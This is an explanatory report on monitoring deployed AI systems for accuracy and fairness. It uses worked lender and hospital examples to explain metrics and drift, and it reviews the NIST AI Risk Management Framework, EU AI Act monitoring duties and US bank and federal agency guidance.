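# Monitoring deployed AI systems for fairness and accuracy

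## What is monitored after launch, and why launch tests go out of date

Banks use AI systems to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to identify patients at risk, employers to sort applications and welfare offices to choose which claims to check. Other systems generate text, such as replies to customers or summaries of medical notes. Monitoring means measuring such a system repeatedly while it is in use, to find out whether its outputs are still correct and whether its errors and benefits are spread evenly across groups of people. Some of those groups share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on the basis of which law or policy forbids unfair treatment. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and the organisation that built it, often a different one, is the developer.

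### Monitoring, testing and auditing

AI systems are now commonly tested before launch, but mostly under controlled conditions, and real use is messier. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for measuring again after launch. The paper was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which held three workshops with more than 250 participants. It defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement, continuous or not, made once a system is at least partly in operation. Much of the material from the workshops consists of open questions. Participants wanted to know who should monitor and how often, and one asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?"

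The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, distinguishes several checks on a bank's models. In validation, generally before a model's first use, experts examine its design, data and test results. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what then happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets may have changed. Internal auditors generally assess whether the bank does this work rigorously rather than repeating it. Outside evaluators could in principle monitor a system too, but a NIST workshop participant observed that their evaluations "are often one-off events".

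Developers, deployers and independent researchers each have limitations as monitors. A developer knows how the model works and can compare many customers, but depends on deployers to report how it performs. A deployer sees the outcomes but may be unable to fix the model. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, note that licences for proprietary medical models may forbid a hospital to adjust them. Independent researchers tend to test models late. In 2022, the software company Epic released the second version of its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By August 2025, it was running in 731 hospitals, but no outside team had reported a test of it across several health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) reported one in February 2026, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of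 an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### Measuring a lender's model

Take an invented lender whose model flags applicants who are likely to default. Among 1,000 applicants in one group, group A, 200 would default if they got a loan. That share, 20%, is the group's base rate. The model flags 240 people, of whom 120 would default. Assume for now that the lender knows the correct answer for every applicant, which specialists call the ground truth or label. (No real lender does, since people it turns down have no loan to default on.)

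| Group A | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 680 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the model flags, here 120 of the 200 applicants who would default, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, here 120 of the 800 who would repay, or 15%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 120 of 240, or 50%, so a loan officer who turns down every flagged applicant will be wrong about half of them. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. It flagged 120 applicants who would default and let through 680 who would repay, so its accuracy is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.

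Accuracy, the figure people ask for first, can be nearly useless. A model that flags nobody is wrong only about the 200 defaulters, so it also scores 80%.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits in 2023 to two county emergency departments that used the first version of Epic's model. Patients had sepsis in 2,253 of the 7,183 visits with an alert and in 3,180 of the 138,702 visits without one. These counts give an accuracy of 94.4%. A model that never raised an alert would have reached 96.3% while missing all 5,433 patients with sepsis. A better reason to doubt Epic's model is that the median alert gave doctors a lead of 0 minutes, which none of the four measures would reveal.

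Many models output a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, if a lender's model is well calibrated, about 20% of the applicants with a predicted default risk of 20% default. A model can rank applicants in the right order and still be badly calibrated, which matters if the lender uses the predicted risk to set interest rates.

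### How a system goes out of date

A launch test measures a model on past cases, and for a lender those cases must be old enough for the borrowers to have repaid or defaulted. The results are therefore somewhat out of date at launch. After that, performance drift, a change over time in how often the system is right, can have several causes.

**Changed inputs.** The lender might start advertising to students, whose short credit histories were rare in the model's training data. A change in a system's inputs over time is called data drift. Moving a system to new sites has a similar effect. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites a system for diagnosing cataracts that was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals. Data drift does not always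 cause problems. The lender's model may still work well if short credit histories indicate the same credit risk for students as they did for earlier applicants.

The **link between inputs and outcomes** can change, so that the same facts about a person predict something different. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting heart disease that became miscalibrated as more patients took statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. This kind of change is harder to catch than data drift because the distribution of inputs can stay the same while the predictions go wrong, so it can be detected only by checking predictions against outcomes.

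**A changed base rate.** *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of surgical cases at US veterans' hospitals that ended in readmission within 30 days fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. A shift like that changes some measures even if the model distinguishes cases from non-cases as well as before. Suppose the economy improves and only 120 of the lender's next 1,000 applicants in group A would default. With the same true and false positive rates, the model flags 72 of those 120 and 132 of the other 880. Precision drops from 50% to 35% while accuracy rises to 82%, so a manager who watched only accuracy would miss the drop in precision.

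At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues set the second version of the sepsis model to a true positive rate of 60% and found a false positive rate of 17%. Both rates are close to the lender's, but only about 4% of the visits they analysed involved sepsis, so precision was 13%.

**Faults in data feeds.** On 17 March 2022 the credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Until 8 April, some scoring models worked out time-dependent facts, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax's own analysis showed that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings. It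 had also sold some of the faulty inputs, so a lender's model could have produced wrong results even if the lender had not changed it.

Launch tests can go out of date when either the model or its use changes. Once a developer ships a new version, the old test results describe a product that is no longer running. Cut-offs also need to be set again. With the second sepsis model, the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A change of use can matter just as much. Davis and colleagues (2022) followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. In its first year, about one in 19 flagged patients was a true case, a precision of about 5%. In February 2021, precision fell to one in 136, or 0.7%, after the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader range of patients. Among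 the original kind of patient, it remained at about one in 22.

Statisticians call the first three covariate shift, concept shift and prior probability shift. In practice, they are harder to separate. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the causes of such shifts occur together more often than not, and the events of spring 2020 fit that conjecture well.

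### The sepsis alerts of 2020

When the pandemic reached the United States, many hospitals were running the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which scores patients and raises an alert above a set threshold. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts week by week, aligning the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. From three weeks before that case to three weeks after it, total daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

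In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) say the pandemic caused the problem by changing the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Their account is informed, since one of them chaired the committee that made the decision. Wong and colleagues published alert counts but did not measure the model's accuracy, so their data cannot confirm this explanation. They note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and that the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain why a larger share of them set off alerts.

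That explains the share better than the total. Sending healthier patients home removes a few alerts and adds none, so the extra 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were newly admitted or getting worse. Many of them probably had COVID-19 and were gravely ill. It is unknown whether the alerts about them were false in the same sense as the lender's false positives. Michigan had reason for the pause either way, because even correct alerts can disrupt an understaffed ward, and many hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial infection.

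The weekly counts also show why it is useful to plot the share of patients with an alert, not just the number of alerts. Between the week of the first case and the week after it, the share rose from 9% to 11%, but the number of daily alerts fell slightly, from 921 to 911, because the hospitals were emptying.

### When the average hides a group

An overall figure can also stay the same because changes in different groups cancel out. For example, an employer's screening tool might sort 1,000 job applicants a month, 800 men and 200 women. At launch, it sorts 80% of each group correctly, or 640 men and 160 women. A year later, after an update, it sorts 680 men and 120 women correctly. The total is still 800, so overall accuracy is still 80%, but accuracy has risen to 85% for men and fallen to 60% for women.

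| Correct decisions | Men (800) | Women (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 640 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| A year later | 680 (85%) | 120 (60%) | 800 (80%) |

A fairness gap is the difference between two groups on a chosen measure, and fairness drift is a change in that gap over time. In this example, the gap in accuracy, one of several competing measures of fairness, grew from zero to 25 percentage points.

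A decline in accuracy for a small group can go unnoticed even when no improvement in another group offsets it, because overall accuracy weights each group by its size. If the tool had become 20 points less accurate for women and stayed the same for men, overall accuracy would have fallen only from 80% to 76%, because women make up a fifth of the applicants. Women account for about 9% of the surgical cases that Davis and colleagues studied, so a ten-point fall in accuracy for women would lower the overall figure by less than one point, which is easy to mistake for normal monthly variation.

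## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks for

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress directed NIST to write general guidance on managing the risks of AI. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary. NIST wrote it for organisations of every size and sector, so the same text has to cover a hospital's sepsis model and a lender's credit model.

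NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of the framework, divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation. Map covers describing what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, and deciding whether to go ahead. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers acting on the results. The lender would put a named person in charge of the default model under Govern, and would record under Map that a creditworthy applicant who is wrongly flagged loses a loan. The rates in the lender's table fall under Measure, and a decision to withdraw the model falls under Manage.

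The functions contain 72 numbered items in total. MEASURE 2.11, for example, is the eleventh item in the second category of Measure. Most items are a single sentence describing an outcome, such as something being in place or documented, and give no method for achieving it. NIST warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may choose which items to apply.

### The items on monitoring

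Two items concern what a deployer should know by launch. Under MEASURE 2.3, the deployer demonstrates the system's performance in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", so a lender that recruits customers online should not rely on a test with people who applied at a branch. Under MEASURE 2.5, the deployer shows that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which the developer built the system. If the lender notes at launch that the training data contained few students, its staff will know to look more closely when the company begins advertising to students.

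Under MEASURE 2.4, the organisation monitors the "functionality and behavior" of the system and its components in production, meaning live use. The mention of components is useful because the 2022 Equifax fault was in a data feed, not in any lender's model. Otherwise, the wording is so loose that a lender could say it monitored functionality and behaviour if it counted flags every week and checked that the server was running, without ever finding out who defaulted.

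MEASURE 2.11 calls for an organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but it doesn't call for repeat evaluations, so one test before launch would satisfy it. The employer's screening tool described earlier would have passed such a test at launch, a year before its fairness gap reached 25 points.

A deployer, then, has to combine items in the framework to find a basis for fairness monitoring. In the introduction to Measure, NIST writes that organisations should test systems before deployment "and regularly while in operation". Under MEASURE 3.1, the organisation regularly tracks known and emerging risks by comparing intended with actual performance. A deployer that identified unfair lending as a risk under Map should therefore be tracking it.

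The rest of MEASURE 3 deals with information that ordinary metrics miss. MEASURE 3.2 covers risks that are hard to measure with current techniques. For the lender, these include wrong flags on applicants it turned down. Under MEASURE 3.3, people affected by a system can report problems and appeal against outcomes, and the organisation uses what it learns in its evaluation. When an applicant successfully appeals against a refusal, the lender gets a correction that its repayment records would never contain.

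Under MEASURE 4, the organisation checks how well its measurements work. It consults domain experts and users on what to measure, asks them whether the results show a system working as intended, and documents improvements and declines in performance. For instance, loan officers may know that the model keeps flagging seasonal workers whose income looks irregular but who repay. If nobody asks the officers, the lender may never think to break its results down by type of employment.

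Two items under Manage connect measurement to action. MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. The University of Michigan's hospital had a similar mechanism in April 2020, a committee that could decide to switch off the sepsis alerts. MANAGE 4.1 calls for the organisation to carry out a monitoring plan after deployment, including ways to collect input from users, hear appeals, override the system, respond to incidents and retire it. Neither item sets a numerical threshold for when poor performance requires action.

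### What NIST means by accuracy and bias

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), another part of the framework, defines accuracy as closeness to the true value or to a value accepted as true. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower defaulted, but a hospital checking its sepsis alerts has to accept a diagnosis as true, even though it is partly a doctor's judgement.

NIST advises organisations to consider false positive and false negative rates. (The false negative rate, 40% for the lender, is the share of real cases that a system misses.) They should also consider how people and the system perform together, and test on data that resembles expected use. NIST lists separate results for different segments of the data only as an option. This wording is weak, because separate results are the only item on the list that would have exposed the screening tool's decline for women.

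Bias, in NIST's usage, can occur without prejudice or any intention to discriminate. It has three main kinds:

- **Systemic bias** comes from the practices of institutions and of society at large. If banks once avoided certain neighbourhoods, people who live there may have short credit histories today, and a model that penalises short histories will carry the old pattern forward.
- **Computational and statistical bias** comes from data and algorithms, often because a sample does not represent the people a system will be used on. The lender's training data has this problem, because it contains outcomes only for applicants whom the lender approved.
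- **Human-cognitive bias** comes from how people interpret and use a system's output. A loan officer might treat a flag as proof for one applicant and as a reason to ask questions for another.

Because of the third kind, a lender has to measure final decisions as well as model outputs. Suppose loan officers overrule 60 of the 240 flags in group A, or 25%, but only 10% of the flags in another group. The lender might find no gap in the model's flags and still refuse loans unevenly.

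NIST also cautions that a system can be free of harmful bias in this sense and still be unfair, for example because people with disabilities cannot use it. If a blind applicant gives up on a lender's online form because it does not work with a screen reader, the model never receives the application, so no calculation on the model's outputs will reveal the problem.

### A monitoring plan for the lender

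The framework sets no thresholds and leaves the hardest decisions to its users. Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation selects its own metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. It also decides how often to review its risk management (GOVERN 1.5), and it sets and documents its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept (MAP 1.5). Two lenders could both follow the framework even if one tolerated a fairness gap of two percentage points and the other a gap of 20.

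NIST offers suggestions for each item, also voluntary, in an online companion called the Playbook. The relevant chapter is NIST's *Measure*. The plan below is one way the lender might put MEASURE 2.4 and 2.11 into practice. The launch figures come from the 1,000 applicants in group A, on the assumption that every applicant without a flag gets a loan. The triggers are invented, and a real lender would need to justify its own.

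| Item | Measure | Data source | Frequency | Trigger | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Missing or impossible values in the inputs | Credit bureau feed | Daily | More than 1% of applications | Data engineer |
| 2.4 | Share of applicants flagged (24% at launch) | Application log | Monthly | Below 20% or above 28% | Model manager |
| 2.4 | Default rate among borrowers without a flag (10.5% at launch) | Repayment records | Quarterly, for loans made a year earlier | Below 8% or above 13% | Credit risk manager |
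| 2.4 | Share of flags that loan officers overrule | Decision log | Monthly | Ten points from the launch figure | Head of lending |
| 2.11 | Gap between groups in the share flagged | Application log, group data | Monthly | Five points wider than at launch | Fair lending officer |
| 2.11 | Gap between groups in the share refused a loan | Decision log, group data | Monthly | Five points wider than at launch | Fair lending officer |
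| 2.11 | Gap between groups in the default rate among borrowers without a flag | Repayment records, group data | Quarterly | Three points wider than at launch | Fair lending officer |
| 2.11 | Successful appeals, by group | Complaints file | Quarterly | Twice the usual number in any group | Complaints manager |

The 10.5% is the default rate among the 760 applicants the model did not flag, 80 of whom defaulted. The alarm also goes off when this rate falls. Fewer defaults are good for a lender, but a fall can also mean that more of the people it turns away would have repaid. In the improved economy described earlier, only 120 of 1,000 applicants would default. The model flags 20.4% of applicants, which is within the permitted range, and misses 48 defaulters among the 796 it does not flag. The default rate in that group drops to 6%, which sets off the alarm. Precision has fallen to 35%, so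 about two in three of the people the lender turns away would have repaid. The plan would have missed this problem if it had a trigger only for rising defaults.

The table omits precision because the lender cannot observe it for refused applicants. The lender can record this gap under MEASURE 1.1.

The plan has other weaknesses. A check for missing or impossible values would not have caught the Equifax fault, because a credit score that is 25 points too low is still a plausible score. Comparing a sample of scores with those from a second bureau might have caught it. The repayment figures are also a year old when they become available, so the faster measures have to serve as early warnings even though they don't show who defaulted.

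The choice of owners in the table matters about as much as the numbers. Under MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so the fairness rows go to somebody outside the modelling team. However, the owners listed may not have the authority to stop the model. To satisfy MANAGE 2.4, the lender should add the name of the person who does, and say how it will process applications while the model is stopped.

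### What practitioners told NIST

By the time NIST held its workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025, the framework was about two years old. Many of the people who attended were still looking for the basics. Rao and colleagues count 33 attendees at the session for federal staff, 26 at one for outside experts and 157 at the largest. (These add up to 216, fewer than the total of more than 250 that they give elsewhere.) They combined notes from the sessions with a review of 87 papers and sorted the material into six categories of monitoring:

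| Category | What an organisation checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently |
| Human factors | Whether outputs are clear and useful to people |
| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it meets laws, standards and policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects are good for people |

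Fairness does not have its own category. It comes up most directly under large-scale impacts, where attendees asked "how do we see certain groups aren't disproportionately experiencing an adverse event". The lack of a separate category does not mean that practitioners do not care about fairness.

The categories partly reflect how NIST's staff sorted the papers. They drafted a list from 23 papers, asked three language models to sort the same papers into "approximately 6 categories", and revised the result after feedback from the workshops. They also focused on systems that generate text and other content, for which group error rates are harder to define than for a credit model. Even so, a deployer that organised its monitoring under these six headings could easily forget to compare groups, a mistake that is less likely when following MEASURE 2.11.

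One attendee asked, "Were performance baselines established?" Others wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The baseline has to come first. In the lender's plan, for example, a later default rate of 6% among borrowers without a flag would mean very little if nobody had recorded the 10.5% rate at launch.

Missing ground truth was another common complaint. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and colleagues, who write that correct answers after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The lender learns the correct answer late for loans it makes and never for loans it refuses. Partial remedies include having experts check a sample of cases.

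Attendees also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is plentiful instead of where the answer is likely to be. The lender could do this without noticing, because its daily and monthly figures are easy to produce and arrive on time. Managers will therefore see them far more often than the default rates that would show whether the model is right.

The complaint about standards is the most relevant to the framework. One attendee described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and another said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." A third did not know what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly. These anonymous remarks come from near-verbatim notes and do not show how many organisations have the same trouble. But the speakers had chosen to attend a NIST event on monitoring, so they were probably better informed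 than most deployers.

### The revision and the change of name

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 tasked NIST with revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In a slide presentation of 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised version as future work. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft for public comment under a new title, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0.

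Read literally, the instruction affects the staffing of AI projects more than the monitoring of AI systems. GOVERN 3 in version 1.0 gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", and MAP 1.2 calls for a team that reflects demographic diversity. MEASURE 2.11, which covers whether a system treats people fairly, contains none of the terms on the White House's list, so NIST could carry out the instruction in full without changing it. The framework's longer discussion of fairness is more likely to be affected, because NIST explains fairness there partly in terms of equity.

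An illustration with the announcement shows the same four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The treatment of fairness could still change, since it sits two levels below the functions in version 1.0. Deployers moving from one version to the other should compare the wording of MEASURE 2.11, the explanation of the three kinds of bias, and the calls for production monitoring in MEASURE 2.4 and MANAGE 4.1. They may lack detailed suggestions for a while, because NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework. The lender has reason to keep its fairness rows whatever NIST changes, because laws against discrimination in lending do not depend on a voluntary framework.

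SI stands for super intelligence, the name that US federal documents now use for artificial intelligence. NIST's publications changed quickly. On 25 August, *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) still used "artificial intelligence (AI)". By 30 September, a general topic page dating from 2017 had the new name in its title, *Super intelligence* (2017). On 22 October, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) listed super intelligence alongside cybersecurity and privacy as an area of technology risk.

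The subject has stayed the same. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, cites the AI Action Plan as the directive behind its work on "super intelligence (SI) incidents". The new name can mislead, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, while federal usage is much broader. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which regulates national banks, uses "SI" in a framework for its examiners that covers credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. Anyone looking for federal guidance on a credit model now has to search for both "AI" and "SI".

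### Whether anyone can fail it

A deployer can hardly fail to comply with the framework, since it chooses which items to follow, how to measure them and how much risk to accept. This is a serious defect, because organisations may cite compliance as evidence of responsible behaviour. Still, there is a good reason to leave the numbers open, since no single threshold would be sensible for both a hospital and a lender. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had a precision of 13% at the University of Michigan. A hospital might accept that if a false alert takes a nurse a few minutes and a true one saves a life. A lender with the same precision would turn away 87 creditworthy applicants for every 13 defaulters.

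Detailed standards also go out of date. Rao and colleagues quote Manheim and colleagues, who doubt that standards written today will be sufficient in a year. A rule about the false positive rates of credit models would have done little to help a company that later replaced its customer service staff with a text generator.

These arguments against NIST choosing the thresholds do not explain why a deployer should be free to have none. NIST could have let deployers choose their own thresholds and still required those following the framework to write them down before launch, along with what happens when the system crosses one. MAP 1.5 comes close by calling for documented risk tolerances, but an organisation may skip the item or write something like "low tolerance for unfair outcomes", which no measurement could contradict.

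A specific plan does make it easier to hold the lender accountable. If the lender writes down a trigger of five points, sees a gap of nine and does nothing, its board or a court can hold it to its own document. Self-assessment alone offers less assurance. As one workshop attendee asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" The voluntary approach also gives lenders a reason to keep their plans vague, because a precise plan leaves more evidence against them. Binding rules can remove that advantage by requiring every lender to keep the same kind of record.

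## What laws and supervisors require, and how far organisations comply

Few rules in the European Union or the United States currently force private companies to keep measuring whether their AI systems are accurate and fair. The EU has passed the broadest law but has postponed most of the parts about monitoring. US bank regulators publish guidance that they do not enforce. New York City requires yearly audits of hiring tools, but few employers have published theirs.

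| Rule | Who it covers | What they measure | How often | Who sees the results | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk systems | Accuracy | Throughout the system's life | Deployers, in the instructions | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Operation, as the instructions direct | No fixed interval | The developer, and authorities if there is a risk | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
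| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Developers of high-risk systems | Performance in use | Throughout the system's life | Authorities | Not postponed, but hard to apply yet |
| US model risk guidance | Banks, mainly those with assets over $30 billion | Outputs against outcomes | The bank decides | Managers and examiners | Current, not enforceable |
| OCC examiner framework | Bank examiners | Average performance and rare harmful events | Depends on the use | Examiners | Current, not enforceable |
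| White House memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Performance and adverse impacts | Periodically | Agency officials | Agencies had to comply by April 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Yearly | The public | Enforced since July 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | What the organisation chooses | The organisation decides | Managers and certifiers | Voluntary |

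### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as judging whether people are creditworthy, sorting job applications or deciding who gets welfare benefits. Others are part of regulated products such as medical devices. If the lender operated in the EU, its default model would be high-risk.

Article 15 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it appropriately accurate and consistent in its performance throughout its life, and to state its accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for deployers. The article sets no minimum accuracy, so the developer of the lender's model could declare 80%, the same accuracy as a model that flags nobody.

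Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months and pass relevant information back to the developer. A deployer with reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the authorities. Because deployers monitor according to the developer's instructions, the quality of the monitoring depends heavily on them. If the instructions do not mention comparing error rates between groups, the article gives the deployer no clear reason to do so. A bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets the monitoring duty.

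Article 72 places the heavier monitoring duties on developers. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, a developer's monitoring system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout the AI system's lifetime. Deployers may provide some of that data. For example, if 50 lenders shared their repayment records with the developer of the model they use, the developer could notice a problem too small to detect at any one lender.

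Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, took effect and delayed them. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the high-risk uses. The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

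The postponement covers the sections of the Act that contain Articles 15 and 26. Article 72 is in a different chapter, as the European Commission's *Article 72* page shows, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use. For AI in regulated products, the original Act did not require monitoring until 2 August 2027. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, interprets the Omnibus as bringing that date forward to 2 August 2026 for certain regulated products.

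That reading follows the dates but leaves developers in an odd position. Monitoring under Article 72 is meant to check that a system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy. Those requirements do not apply yet, and neither do most of the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A cautious developer could start collecting data now, but an authority would struggle to show that a developer who did not monitor had broken the law.

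The Omnibus also made the monitoring plan more flexible. The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a template, but the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties begin. Developers will still have to include the plan in their technical documentation. National bodies that enforce equality law can request this documentation through the authorities that supervise the AI market, and so can find out whether a developer planned to look for unequal errors.

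Older systems get a wider exemption. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on the market, so a lender could buy a copy in 2029 of a credit model first sold in 2027 and still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities, such as those that welfare offices use, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

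This exemption continues even if a system's performance drifts. A credit model from 2027 might become much less accurate by 2032 and remain exempt because its design had not changed. The exemption gives a developer some reason not to redesign a failing model, although customers' complaints may be a stronger reason to redesign it.

The Omnibus adds a new Article 4a, which allows deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, but the relevant paragraph "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

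### What US bank supervisors ask for

The US document most relevant to the lender's default model is the April 2026 guidance that distinguishes validation, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The accompanying letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), says that the new guidance replaces guidance from 2011. The old guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year. Under the new guidance, the frequency of monitoring depends on the model, how much new data is available and how important the model is to the bank.

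The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It encourages a bank to consider adjusting or rebuilding a model if outcomes analysis shows errors that stay outside the bank's own thresholds. It recommends the same analysis for models bought from a vendor. A bank can do this even if the vendor withholds its code, for example by counting how many of the borrowers the model did not flag went on to default.

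The guidance largely omits fairness. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A model that wrongly rejects creditworthy applicants from one group costs the lender some interest, but if the group is small, the loss may not be material. The lender could then follow the guidance closely and still leave fairness checks out of its monitoring plan.

The guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but examiners can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking. In practice, a missing monitoring plan becomes a problem for the bank mainly once something else has gone wrong.

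The OCC's bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on both compliance and financial soundness. The bulletin announced an upcoming request for information on how banks use AI, so the regulators may add to their guidance later.

The April guidance does not cover generative AI, such as a chatbot that answers customers, or agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. An opinion piece in American Banker complained that this left bankers to sort out many of the questions themselves. On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly addressed this with a framework for its examiners. The OCC says that the April guidance covers other kinds of AI and that the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The lender's default model would therefore fall under the April guidance, and a chatbot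 that explains its loans would fall under the November framework.

The OCC's supervisory framework for banks treats performance monitoring and testing separately. In Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adjust its metrics, thresholds and procedures for raising an alarm according to how much harm a system could do, how independently it acts, how variable its outputs are and how fast it changes. The appropriate range, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is.

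The law firm's summary adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, a useful point missing from the April guidance. For example, the lender's chatbot might answer 10,000 questions a month with 99.9% accuracy. If the ten wrong answers told eligible people that they could not apply for a loan, the lender would still need to find those errors.

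The OCC judges a system's risk by what it can do rather than how advanced it is. It gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. For the lender, this suggests that a basic tool that automatically rejects applications needs closer monitoring than an advanced one that drafts internal memos.

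None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. A bank can still use it to anticipate examiners' questions, and one with no thresholds for its chatbot would be wise to prepare an answer. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that new OCC and FDIC standards direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation. Examiners may therefore not press banks very hard on fairness monitoring, which is largely process and documentation unless a lawsuit makes it a financial risk.

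### Federal agencies and the retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies face stricter rules than private companies when they use AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued memo M-25-21, which Rao and colleagues cite as the source of continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies. Its rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as whether someone receives a benefit.

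An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, write an impact assessment, and then monitor the system on an ongoing basis, with periodic human review, for performance problems and adverse effects, including possible violations of civil rights law. The memo gave agencies a year to adopt these practices and required them to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. It sets no numerical threshold. It replaced a 2024 memo that explicitly required agencies to assess and reduce unfair differences between groups.

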